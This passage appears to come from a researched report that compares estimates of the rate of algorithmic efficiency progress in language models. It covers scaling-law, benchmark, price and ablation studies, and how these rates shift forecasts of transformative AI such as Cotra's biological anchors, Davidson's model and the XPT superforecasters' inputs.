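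Mertens and colleagues compare the 7.5× with a nearly 5,000-fold increase in the compute of the top-scoring model, from about 8×10²³ FLOP for Llama 2 70B to 4×10²⁷ for GPT-4.5. This exaggerates how fast compute grew, because the GPT-4.5 figure is one of the outside guesses and is about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run Epoch knows of. When they left those guesses out, the top-scoring model became DeepSeek V3, with around 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B.

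Differences in efficiency between developers are larger than the shared gain. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft and Nvidia were about 61 times as efficient. Within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. The regression treats a developer's advantage as fixed, so if one company pulls ahead during the sample, much of its improvement goes into the remainder. Forecasting the first TAI system requires the rate of progress of whichever developer is leading, including its private techniques, and that could be well above the shared rate.

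The dataset also shows how much catch-up progress can differ from average progress. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro after adjusting for guessing. The compute needed fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. A model had passed the threshold by January 2023 and the data end in March 2025, so these declines amount to at least 5× and 50× a year. These rates are similar to Scher's, but average shared progress in the same data was 3.5× a year. Some of the gap arises because the catch-up estimates include only record-holders. When efficiency varies 41-fold within a company, the least compute needed to pass a threshold will tend to fall as developers release more models, even if the typical recipe doesn't improve.

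### Falling prices

The price of inference, the compute that a trained model uses to answer a request, has fallen very fast for a given quality of answer. This decline does not directly measure algorithmic efficiency. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models with the best combination of price and performance, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by 5.3× a year on difficult science questions and 11.7× on competition mathematics. Developers bill by the token, a short piece of text, and other researchers found that the price per token fell by 10× to 1,000× a year. That measure doesn't account for the many more tokens that reasoning models use for each answer.

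Prices also fall when chips improve and when competition cuts profit margins. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models whose weights anyone can download. Many companies can offer such a model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. Prices for these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on both benchmarks. Dividing by the improvement in hardware gave 3.2× and 3.3×, which they describe as algorithmic progress of around 3× a year. The 90% interval on the science questions runs from 1.5× to 6.8×.

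The 3× yearly fall in the price of a fixed benchmark score matches Ho and colleagues' estimate for pre-training, but this is probably a coincidence. A developer can train a model for longer without changing the cost of running it, or make it cheaper to run without saving on training. The price of a fixed score also measures catch-up, because some model must reach the score before others can offer it for less. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose between 3× and 18× a year, because the models grew and reasoned for longer.

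The compute needed to run a model matters for some forecasts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses it to calculate how much research AI systems could do on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli also reports that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, more than estimates of any other input to the paper's model.

### A best guess of 10× a year

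In the same 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho collected the available estimates and gave his own. He thinks the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 10× a year, counting all training compute, including post-training. His 80% interval is 2× to 50×. He didn't calculate the estimate from a formula, and he says it might change from day to day.

For pre-training alone, Ho is willing to say only "several times per year", since the intervals in the literature range from 1.1× to 300×. He is somewhat reassured that different methods all allow for fast progress. But the methods aren't fully independent, because Ho was the lead author of both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, and most of the studies rely on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss-20b with about as much compute as GPT-3, and the newer model does far better on MMLU, an older knowledge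 test. From this comparison, Ho estimates an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year.

The evidence on post-training is thinner, because developers publish little about how much compute they use for it. Ho's table includes an informal estimate from Anthropic of 3× a year, given without reasoning. If that were right, and post-training gains multiplied with a 3× rate for pre-training, the total would be 9× a year, close to Ho's guess. The table also lists one-off gains of roughly 10× from reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks, and usually 5× to 30× from individual post-training techniques. To convert these into an annual rate, a forecaster has to assume how often similar gains will occur. One 10× gain every three years adds about 0.33 OOM a year, which combined with 3× from pre-training makes about 6.5× a year.

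Benchmarks might also overstate the rate if developers train their models specifically to do well on the tests. Ho thinks this is a reason to be slightly more sceptical of fast progress. The Rosetta Stone team looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks whose results developers publish with benchmarks whose results they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

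The intervals in the table below aren't directly comparable. Some describe statistical uncertainty within one method, while Scher and Ho include their own judgement about what the methods miss.

| Estimate | Data | Method | Yearly factor | Interval | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with a time trend | 3× | 1.5–64× | Average progress in pre-training |
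| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Up to 179 models, from 2023 on | Capability scale, with k from 12 LLaMA models | 6× | 1–50× (across families) | Progress among the most capable models, with some post-training |
| MIRI | Models from 2023 to 2025 | Cheapest model at each capability level | 16× (median) to 60× (weighted) | 2–200× (80%, around a guess of 20×) | Catch-up, with some post-training |
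| Mertens and colleagues | 809 non-reasoning models, 2022–2025 | Regression with period and developer effects | 3.5× (from 7.5× between periods) | None given | Average progress shared by developers |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark costs, 2024–2025 | Price of a fixed score, adjusted for chips and competition | 3× | 1.5–6.8× (90%, science questions) | Catch-up in the cost of running models |
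| Epoch AI (Ho's review) | Published estimates | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | All training compute, including post-training |

None of these estimates measures frontier progress with post-training fully included. The Rosetta Stone figure of 6× comes closest, because it follows the most capable models and excludes known distilled ones. Its scores reflect post-training, but also the extra compute that reasoning models use while answering, so the figure may include gains that came from more inference compute rather than better algorithms. Ho's 10× estimates the right quantity, but it is a judgement based on studies that mostly measure something else. Each figure is well within the other's range, and the evidence gives no strong reason to prefer either.

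With a gap of 6 OOM and physical compute growing 4× a year, the eight-month halving time gave a wait of 5.7 years. Algorithmic efficiency growth of 6× a year shortens the wait to 4.3 years, and 10× shortens it to 3.7. The ends of Ho's interval give 6.6 years at 2× and 2.6 years at 50×. Using Scher's 60× for frontier progress gives 2.5 years.

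## Did the gains come from better algorithms, larger scale or better data?

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' algorithms don't look that different. He suggests that the gains may have come mostly from better training data, or that a few inventions may have become more valuable as training runs grew.

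The source of the gains affects how far a forecaster can extrapolate the rate of algorithmic progress. Gains from new ideas might continue if spending on compute slowed, but gains from larger scale would slow too. Gains from data depend on how much more good text developers can find, buy or generate.

### Removing one improvement at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They began with ablations, replacing one part of a modern model with an older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

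The experiments used a tiny transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Reverting to an older optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters at each step, multiplied the compute needed by 1.67. An older method of encoding each token's position in the text multiplied it by 1.44, and an older activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies, multiplied it by 1.17. Changing where the network rescales its internal signals had the largest effect, a factor of 1.87. Different learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference.

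The team also compared the full modern model with an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from LSTM to transformer, predicts a total gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was only 7.9×. For the changes that came after the first transformers, the predicted gain was 3.55× and the measured gain was 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old component hurts performance more in a modern system than it did in its original setting. For the same reason, a forecaster who multiplies published gains from separate techniques will probably overestimate the total.

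The measured gains also depend on the method. When the team used individual training curves instead of lines fitted across many model sizes, the 1.33× gain rose to 2.7× and the 7.9× gain fell to 5.9×.

They couldn't test three other improvements, so they used estimates from the literature: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network for each token, 3× for better data, and 1.6× for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Including these brings the total to about 76×, which is still only about 1/290 of 22,000×.

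Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, ran similar tests on models of about 50 and 110 million parameters. They expected some innovations to help equally at every scale and others to help mainly in large runs. Three of the first kind gave a combined gain of 3.5× in the smaller model, close to the 3.6× from multiplying their separate gains, so they overlapped very little. In the larger model they gave only 1.8×, so their benefit did depend on scale.

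Two changes to attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others, made the smaller model less efficient, at 0.67× and 0.52× the baseline. In the larger model the losses were small, at 0.93× and 0.96×. Sanderson and colleagues take this as confirmation that such changes need scale to help. The evidence is weak, because they tested only two sizes, stopped each run well before it converged and never reached a size at which the changes helped.

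### LSTMs and transformers at different scales

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. All the models used the same text, and the team tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted the rest with a power law:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

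C is training compute, and the exponent a determines how quickly the loss falls as compute rises. The fitted exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for a transformer with 2017-style components and 0.093 for a modern one. The switch from LSTMs to transformers raised the exponent much more than the later components did.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2017, the advantage is about 77-fold. Sanderson and colleagues estimated a 20- to 50-fold advantage from the translation results in the original transformer paper.

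Switching from "Kaplan" to "Chinchilla" scaling also becomes more valuable with scale. In an influential 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a bigger model and relatively little on more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and data should grow at about the same pace. Following the earlier advice made small runs slightly less efficient and large runs much less efficient.

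Using these pieces, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the gain over an LSTM to a scale of 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. Because the factors multiply, the table gives each one's share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan scaling | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
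| Mixture of experts and smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total. A gain of 3,360× from 2012 to 2023 is about 2.1× a year. The 22,000× estimate is 6.5 times larger, and the team suggests that data, tokenisers, many small innovations or errors in the fitted slopes could explain the difference.

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, is based on the first version and gives a total of 21,400× by 2025. The revised total of 3,360× is lower partly because it ends in 2023, when training runs were smaller.

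The main weakness of the 2023 estimate is that it extrapolates the fitted lines about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest runs, which used on the order of 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that distance, a small error in slope produces a huge error in the total. When the team varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP to their measured values, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. A cruder test that also let those losses change gave a range of 17× to 2.16 million×. In both tests, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain.

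The LSTM slope is also less certain than its narrow statistical interval suggests. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but almost nobody has tried to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Exponents also vary between experiments, and Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 for transformers with different data and a different tokeniser, compared with 0.093 here. Scale dependence is better supported than any particular multiplier, since the gap widened within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

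### How growing compute can look like better algorithms

Suppose two architectures follow power laws with the same irreducible loss, and the new one's exponent is r times the old one's. To match a new model trained with C FLOP, a developer using the old architecture would need a constant times C^r. Dividing that by C gives the compute-equivalent gain of the new architecture:

gain = k × C^(r − 1)

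The constant k depends on where the two curves start. If r is 1, the gain is the same at every scale. If r is 1.3, the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute (10^0.3 ≈ 2). If compute grows 4× a year, the gain then grows about 1.5× a year (4^0.3 ≈ 1.5), even if no algorithmic advances follow the new architecture.

The fitted exponents imply a similar figure. The 2017-style transformer's exponent is 1.33 times the LSTM's (0.089/0.067), which gives about 1.6× a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate growth of 63% a year for modern mixture-of-experts transformers measured against LSTMs. Measured against ordinary modern transformers, the same sequence of models has a constant 2× advantage, so the growth rate is zero.

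The formula behind the eight-month halving time assumes that new algorithms don't change the slope of the scaling curve. If later models are both larger and on a steeper curve, the formula counts some of the benefit of scale as progress over time. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, therefore regards the eight-month figure as mostly an artefact of the method. This is plausible but unproven, because Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed the total from their own experiments and did not refit the historical data.

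For a TAI forecast, the reference algorithm has to match the one in the compute requirement. A requirement stated for 2020 algorithms is already measured in transformer FLOP, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were transformers, so any further gain over LSTMs does not reduce it.

In the worked example, the gap is 6 OOM and compute grows 0.60 OOM a year. If the only measured progress is the 1.5× a year relative to LSTMs, or 0.18 OOM, adding the two rates gives 0.78 OOM a year and a wait of 7.7 years. But if the 6 OOM are in transformer FLOP, the extra 0.18 OOM doesn't count and the wait is 10 years, so including it makes the forecast 2.3 years too short.

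A forecaster could also do the whole calculation in LSTM FLOP. The gap would then be 1.3 times as large, at 7.8 OOM, and would still take 10 years to close at 0.78 OOM a year. The error comes from measuring the gap with one architecture and the rate of progress with another.

The same problem affects the Chinchilla correction. The formula gives a 3.7× gain at 2023 scale but more than 200× at 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run. The larger figure is the gain over a hypothetical developer who still follows the 2020 advice. This gain doesn't bring TAI closer if the compute requirement already assumes Chinchilla scaling.

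If someone later invents an architecture whose exponent is 1.3 times that of today's transformers, and it starts out equally efficient, its growing advantage does help meet a requirement stated in transformer FLOP. The wait in the example would then be 7.7 years. Mixture of experts may already have a growing advantage of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues treat its gain as a constant 2×, but Forethought cites two scaling studies in which the gain increases with compute. One estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP.

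Using the first version of the paper, Forethought also estimated that if compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155× instead of 21,400×, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the 155× gain still comes from the one-time switch to transformers. Forethought thinks this could make progress at constant compute either slower or faster than forecasters expect, because larger training runs may enable inventions that researchers could not have found at smaller scales.

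The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction can't explain the high estimates for models released since 2023, because nearly all of those models are transformers built after the correction. The Rosetta Stone estimate is 6× a year, and Mertens and colleagues estimate 3.5×. Other scale-dependent changes might contribute, but nobody has measured them with comparable experiments.

### About 30% a year from core algorithms

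Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, tries to estimate how much algorithms have contributed since 2018. He puts the total gain from core training algorithms at no more than about 10×, excluding the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He attributes perhaps 3× to mixture of experts and less than 1.5× to five smaller changes combined, which Gundlach and colleagues examined, and allows another 2× for inventions they missed. A tenfold gain over that period is about 30% a year, or 0.11 OOM a year. Because Byrnes relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, his estimate is not independent of theirs.

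He treats other improvements separately. Methods that let models handle longer texts are probably very important, but he can't quantify their effect. Engineers also speed up training on particular chips, but only until the chips are in use 100% of the time. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers has changed what models can do in ways that he thinks can't easily be expressed as efficiency gains.

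As a check, he looks at AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy puts its training cost at $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2. That is a 600-fold reduction in seven years, or a halving every nine months, which at first seems to support the eight-month figure.

Byrnes suggests that it could break down as follows:

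- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better training algorithms
- 2.5× from engineering optimisations
- 8× from better data

The factors multiply to 600, but only the total is measured, and Byrnes says he didn't check the breakdown in detail. Still, the breakdown shows that costs can fall quickly even when algorithms improve slowly. On his numbers, training algorithms improved by only about 1.26× a year.

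Byrnes was responding in part to a much higher estimate from Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei called efficiency improvements "compute multipliers". A multiplier of 2 halves the cost of reaching a given score. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2× and occasionally very large ones of about 10×. A 2020 paper from his team had put the yearly gain at 1.68×, and he guessed that it was now perhaps 4×.

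Byrnes argues that a forecaster's figure for compute would already include some of these gains. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed. It buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. Inside the company this looks like a 1.5× improvement, but utilisation has only returned to its original level, so a forecaster who multiplies the growth in compute by 1.5 counts the same gain twice. New chips that calculate efficiently with less precise numbers create a similar problem. Making models work at that precision can look like algorithmic progress, but the hardware figures already include the saving.

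Amodei's wording supports part of this objection. He says that new hardware has the same effect as a better algorithm, and that the earlier 1.68× figure left hardware out. If his 4× includes the roughly 30% annual growth in hardware performance per dollar, removing that alone leaves about 3.1×.

Another of Byrnes's arguments is weaker. He finds 4× a year implausible because seven years at that rate would multiply efficiency by 16,000, and he thinks Amodei must believe in a gain of at least about 3,000×. But Amodei says progress has probably sped up. If the rate rose smoothly from 1.68× in 2020 to 4× in 2025, the gain over those five years would be only about 120×. That is still more than Byrnes attributes to core algorithms, but data and engineering could supply much of the difference.

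### The case for data

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that forecasters should separate AI progress into compute, algorithms and data. He thinks data accounts for a large part of what they call algorithmic progress. He bases this mainly on his experience in the field and warns that he offers no detailed evidence.

Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which he says has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs vastly better. Llama 2's training data was mostly lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3's also included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble the tests researchers use to compare models. Millidge compares Llama 2 to a child sitting an exam without ever having been to school, and Qwen3 to one whose parents have prepared them for it since birth.

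Compute estimates partly support the example. Llama 2 70B and the Qwen3 model in Scher's comparison took about the same compute to train, so scale doesn't explain the improvement between them. But the Qwen3 model is a mixture of experts and a reasoning model, so data isn't the only thing that changed.

Millidge also points to the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data to the large developers and each took in around $1 billion. Developers pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they build copies of websites for models to practise on. Millidge doubts that teaching models human skills one at a time would lead quickly to human-level AI, and the need for so much expert work has moved him slightly towards longer timelines.

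He proposed training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran a similar test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took published model recipes (GPT-2 to OLMo-2) and public text datasets (OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb) from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They couldn't compare losses, as Gundlach and colleagues had, because a loss is only meaningful for a particular dataset.

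At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the change in data had the same effect as using 12.0× as much compute, and the change in models had the same effect as using 3.7× as much. Measured in orders of magnitude, about two-thirds of the combined gain came from data and one-third from models. Seven months earlier, Byrnes had published a similar guess for nanochat, with 8× from data and 5× from training algorithms.

The gains from data and models overlap here too. Data alone improved efficiency by 1.51× a year and models alone by 1.24×, but the two together gave only 1.57×. Over six years, the combined gain compounds to about 15×, whereas multiplying the separate six-year gains of 12.0× and 3.7× would give 44×. Patel and Han describe the improvements as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but this doesn't mean that the compute multipliers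 can be multiplied.

The choice of benchmark also affects the result. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have ranked the collections differently.

Data quality may matter less in large models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text wastes a larger share of it. Large models need far more text, and developers who filter aggressively may have to train on the same pages many times, which tends to work less well than using a bigger, lower-quality collection. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering becomes less useful as compute grows, until not filtering at all works best. Much of the value of model research came from making larger runs possible,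 by keeping training stable and fitting longer texts into memory. That value doesn't appear in Patel and Han's small runs. For leading models, their 12.0× gain from data may therefore be too high, and their 3.7× gain from model recipes too low.

Most of the text collections are selections from the same crawl of the web, so filtering can improve them only up to a limit. Synthetic data might avoid that limit, but Patel and Han did not test it. They also did not test expert-written data, which is central to Millidge's case.

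### Why neither explanation is complete

Gundlach et al. and Millidge measure different things, so their claims do not directly contradict each other. The 22,000× estimate and the reconstruction both use loss. Training on synthetic exam questions may barely lower a model's loss on ordinary text but greatly improve its benchmark results. Scale dependence could therefore explain much of the progress in loss, while data could explain much of the progress on benchmarks.

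Ho thinks that both data and scale matter, but he isn't convinced that either fully accounts for the measured gains. If the gains came entirely from data, mostly through distillation and synthetic text, studies that try to exclude distilled models should find much slower progress, yet some still find very fast rates. On scale, he doesn't want to rely too heavily on one study with small experiments, whose first version gave a rate of about 2.2× a year, well below his own guess of 10×. Capabilities have also kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which he thinks data explains better. The two explanations would overlap if better data made the scaling curve steeper, which is possible.

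These accounts imply much lower rates for pre-training than the recent benchmark studies do. The table applies these rates to the same gap of 6 orders of magnitude, measured in today's transformer FLOP, and assumes that physical compute grows 4× a year.

| Source of progress | Yearly factor | OOM a year | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and data, 2019–2025 (Patel and Han) | 1.57× | 0.20 | 7.5 |
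| Core algorithms since 2018 (Byrnes) | 1.3× | 0.11 | 8.4 |
| Models alone, 2019–2025 (Patel and Han) | 1.24× | 0.09 | 8.6 |

These rates are probably too low for a TAI forecast because they leave out post-training. Patel and Han note that much of the progress of the last two years came from reinforcement learning. Forethought knows of no conclusive evidence but suspects that reinforcement learning also depends on scale, since a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before a developer can reward its successes. If that is right, some of the fastest recent gains also depend on continued growth in compute.

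## What rates did earlier forecasts assume, and what did their errors cost?

Forecasters had to choose a rate of algorithmic progress before most of these measurements existed. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, the best known of the period, assumed that algorithms would improve by 1.2× to 1.4× a year. Tom Davidson's 2023 model started from her figures and used about 1.3×. Most later estimates are around 3× a year or higher.

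The two forecasts' assumptions about growth in compute and algorithms can be checked against data from the years since, but their arrival dates can't yet be, because TAI has not arrived. This section therefore measures the effect of an error by how far a forecast's date moves when a measured value replaces the assumed one.

### Cotra's six anchors

In her September 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that her quantitative estimates were "very much in flux". Her method treats the human brain as proof that some amount of compute is enough to produce general intelligence. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, there is no single obvious answer to how much compute "trained" the brain, so she used six estimates. One is the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, another is all the computation performed over evolution, and a third starts from the amount of information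 in the human genome. The other three start from the brain's computing power and differ in how long the model must work on each training example, from seconds to months.

Cotra gave each anchor its own rate of algorithmic progress and a limit on the total gain after 2020. The yearly factors and the last column in the table below follow from her halving times. The last column assumes that progress continues at the stated rate until it reaches the limit.

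| Anchor | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Halving time | Yearly factor | Largest total gain | Years to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 1.22× | 100× | 23 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 1.26× | 100× | 20 |
| Genome | 3×10³³ | 3 years | 1.26× | 1,000× | 30 |
| Medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ | 2 years | 1.41× | 1,000× | 20 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 1.41× | 10,000× | 27 |
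| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 1.41× | 100,000× | 33 |

The rates and limits differ because Cotra thought a low compute requirement leaves less room for improvement. If a lifetime's worth of computation is enough, training is already fairly efficient and further savings should be hard to find.

With these assumptions, Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance that developers could afford the compute for TAI by 2030, and 46% by 2050. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) summarised her earlier conclusions as roughly a 15% chance of TAI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. By August 2022 she had moved her median to 2040.

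### Why Cotra chose a slow rate

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, she relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image classifiers. She also cited their report that the time commercial software needed to solve a set of linear programming problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. She did not examine Katja Grace's 2013 study of six areas of computing in detail, but used a colleague's reading of it, which put the halving time at 13 to 36 months.

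Cotra then lengthened these halving times for two reasons. First, the studies measured narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which many researchers could work on directly. No one has trained a transformative model yet, so researchers can only reduce the computation it would need by working on substitutes such as image classifiers and language models. Second, a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control, and halving its total training computation could require progress on all of them. Cotra said there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment and that some readers would adjust in the other direction.

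If the true rate was 3× a year (0.48 OOM), Cotra's average of about 1.3× (0.11 OOM) was too low by about 0.36 OOM a year. Her main source, Hernandez and Brown, estimated a 16-month doubling time, or 1.7× a year (0.23 OOM). That estimate was already too low by about 0.25 OOM, roughly 70% of her shortfall, and her downward adjustment added the other 0.11.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, blames the choice of an easy target, AlexNet, but Hernandez and Brown got almost the same result for the harder ResNet-50 target. The choice of task mattered more, because a forecaster who gave Hernandez and Brown's six-month halving time for machine translation as much weight as their image result would have started from a rate above 2× a year.

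### The limits on total progress

Cotra's limits on total algorithmic progress matter as much as her assumed rates. At 3× a year, progress would reach a 1,000-fold limit in a little over six years, so the medium-horizon anchor would have hit it in 2026. Correcting the halving time in her model but keeping the limits changes the 2030 forecast considerably and the 2050 forecast very little.

With a two-year halving time, the medium-horizon requirement falls by 1.5 OOM between 2020 and 2030. At 3× a year it falls by 3 OOM, the most the limit allows. The slower rate also reaches 3 OOM by 2040. Without the limit, 3× a year would have given a reduction of 4.8 OOM by 2030 and 9.5 by 2040. Cotra's low rate mainly reduced her probabilities for the next ten or fifteen years, and her limits reduced those for later decades.

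It is harder to say whether Cotra's limits were wrong. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain exceeds five of the six, but it includes the switch to transformers, which her requirements already assume.

### What Davidson's model added

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson models algorithmic progress, which he calls software, as the result of research spending. He fitted a growth model to past data and estimated that each doubling of cumulative software research produces about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. He expected cumulative research to grow about 20% a year at first, and 25% once investors recognise how valuable advanced AI could be. At the higher rate, efficiency grows about 31% a year (25% × 1.25) and doubles every 2.2 years.

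Davidson's result depends on the past rate he used in the fit, although it looks more like a derivation than Cotra's judgement does. In most of the measurements he reviewed, algorithmic efficiency doubled every one to two years. He followed Cotra in making what he called the "conservative assumption" that progress towards AI able to perform all cognitive tasks is slower, with a doubling time of 2.5 years. Two of the most widely cited forecasts therefore used the same estimate of past progress, and their agreement was not independent evidence for it.

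Davidson's best guess is that AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than TAI, would require 10³⁶ FLOP. When he sampled the requirement from a distribution based on Cotra's, his median date was 2043, compared with 2053 for her framework. The difference comes partly from larger budgets and partly from AI speeding up research and the economy.

Davidson estimated that replacing his conservative software rate with a faster one would bring the date forward by 2 to 5 years. He also reran the model with a requirement distribution centred on about 10³¹ FLOP, which is 5 OOM lower. The median moved from 2043 to late 2033, and the date with a 20% cumulative probability moved from 2032 to 2028. The median moved by about two years per OOM, so by this measure his choice of software rate mattered about as much as an error of 1 to 2.5 OOM in the requirement.

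### Forecasters who were closer on algorithms

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) produced another set of inputs from the same period. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) uses the superforecasters' median answers in Cotra's model but keeps her distribution for the compute requirement. Each relevant question was answered by only 31 or 32 superforecasters.

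| | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Spending on the largest training run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Chance that the compute for TAI is affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| By 2050 | 46% | 20% |
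| By 2100 | 78% | 60% |
| Median year | about 2050 | about 2090 |

The superforecasters expected algorithmic progress of about 1.5× a year, faster than Cotra did, but their inputs give a median date for transformative AI 40 years later than hers. Hadshar attributes most of the difference to the price of compute and the growth of spending. Cotra's inputs from 2025 imply that the compute in the largest training run grows about 1.7× a year, compared with 1.3× for the superforecasters.

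The forecasts also start from different amounts of training compute. Multiplying the cost of the largest run by FLOP per dollar gives 3.8×10²⁷ FLOP for Cotra in 2025 and 2.5×10²⁵ for the superforecasters in 2024. The largest known run of 2025, Grok 4's, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, so Cotra's starting point was about eight times too high, while the superforecasters' was well below what the largest run used a year later. Many of the superforecasters had taken current costs and applied a modest multiplier.

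The two algorithmic rates aren't fully comparable. Tournament participants forecast how much less compute it would take to match AlexNet by 2024 and 2030, while Cotra forecast progress towards TAI and had adjusted for the difference. Hadshar tested this by lengthening the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years, the same proportion Cotra seemed to have used, and found that the outputs barely changed.

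This result is expected if Hadshar kept Cotra's limits on total progress. Algorithms would reach a 1,000-fold limit in 16 years at a halving time of 1.6 years, or in 27 years at 2.7, both long before 2090. The test shows that the algorithmic rate has little effect on a late median in a model with limits, but the rate could still matter for 2030, when progress would be below those limits.

The superforecasters expected a slowdown for reasons that came up again in later debates. Some argued that very high growth rates tend to revert to the mean. Others pointed out that researchers were concentrating on larger models rather than cheaper ones, or that people might stop working on this benchmark. In December 2022, two months after the tournament closed, Erdil and Besiroglu published a halving time of about nine months for image classifiers.

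With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% probability of TAI by 2070. The superforecasters' own median probability, in a survey after the tournament, was 3.75%, with TAI defined as a year in which the world economy grows more than 15%.

### Single values and hidden uncertainty

Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed Cotra's model in 2022. With two more years of data than she had, he guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also considered the model overconfident because, as Astral Codex Ten quotes him, it treated the halving times for compute prices and algorithmic efficiency as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time".

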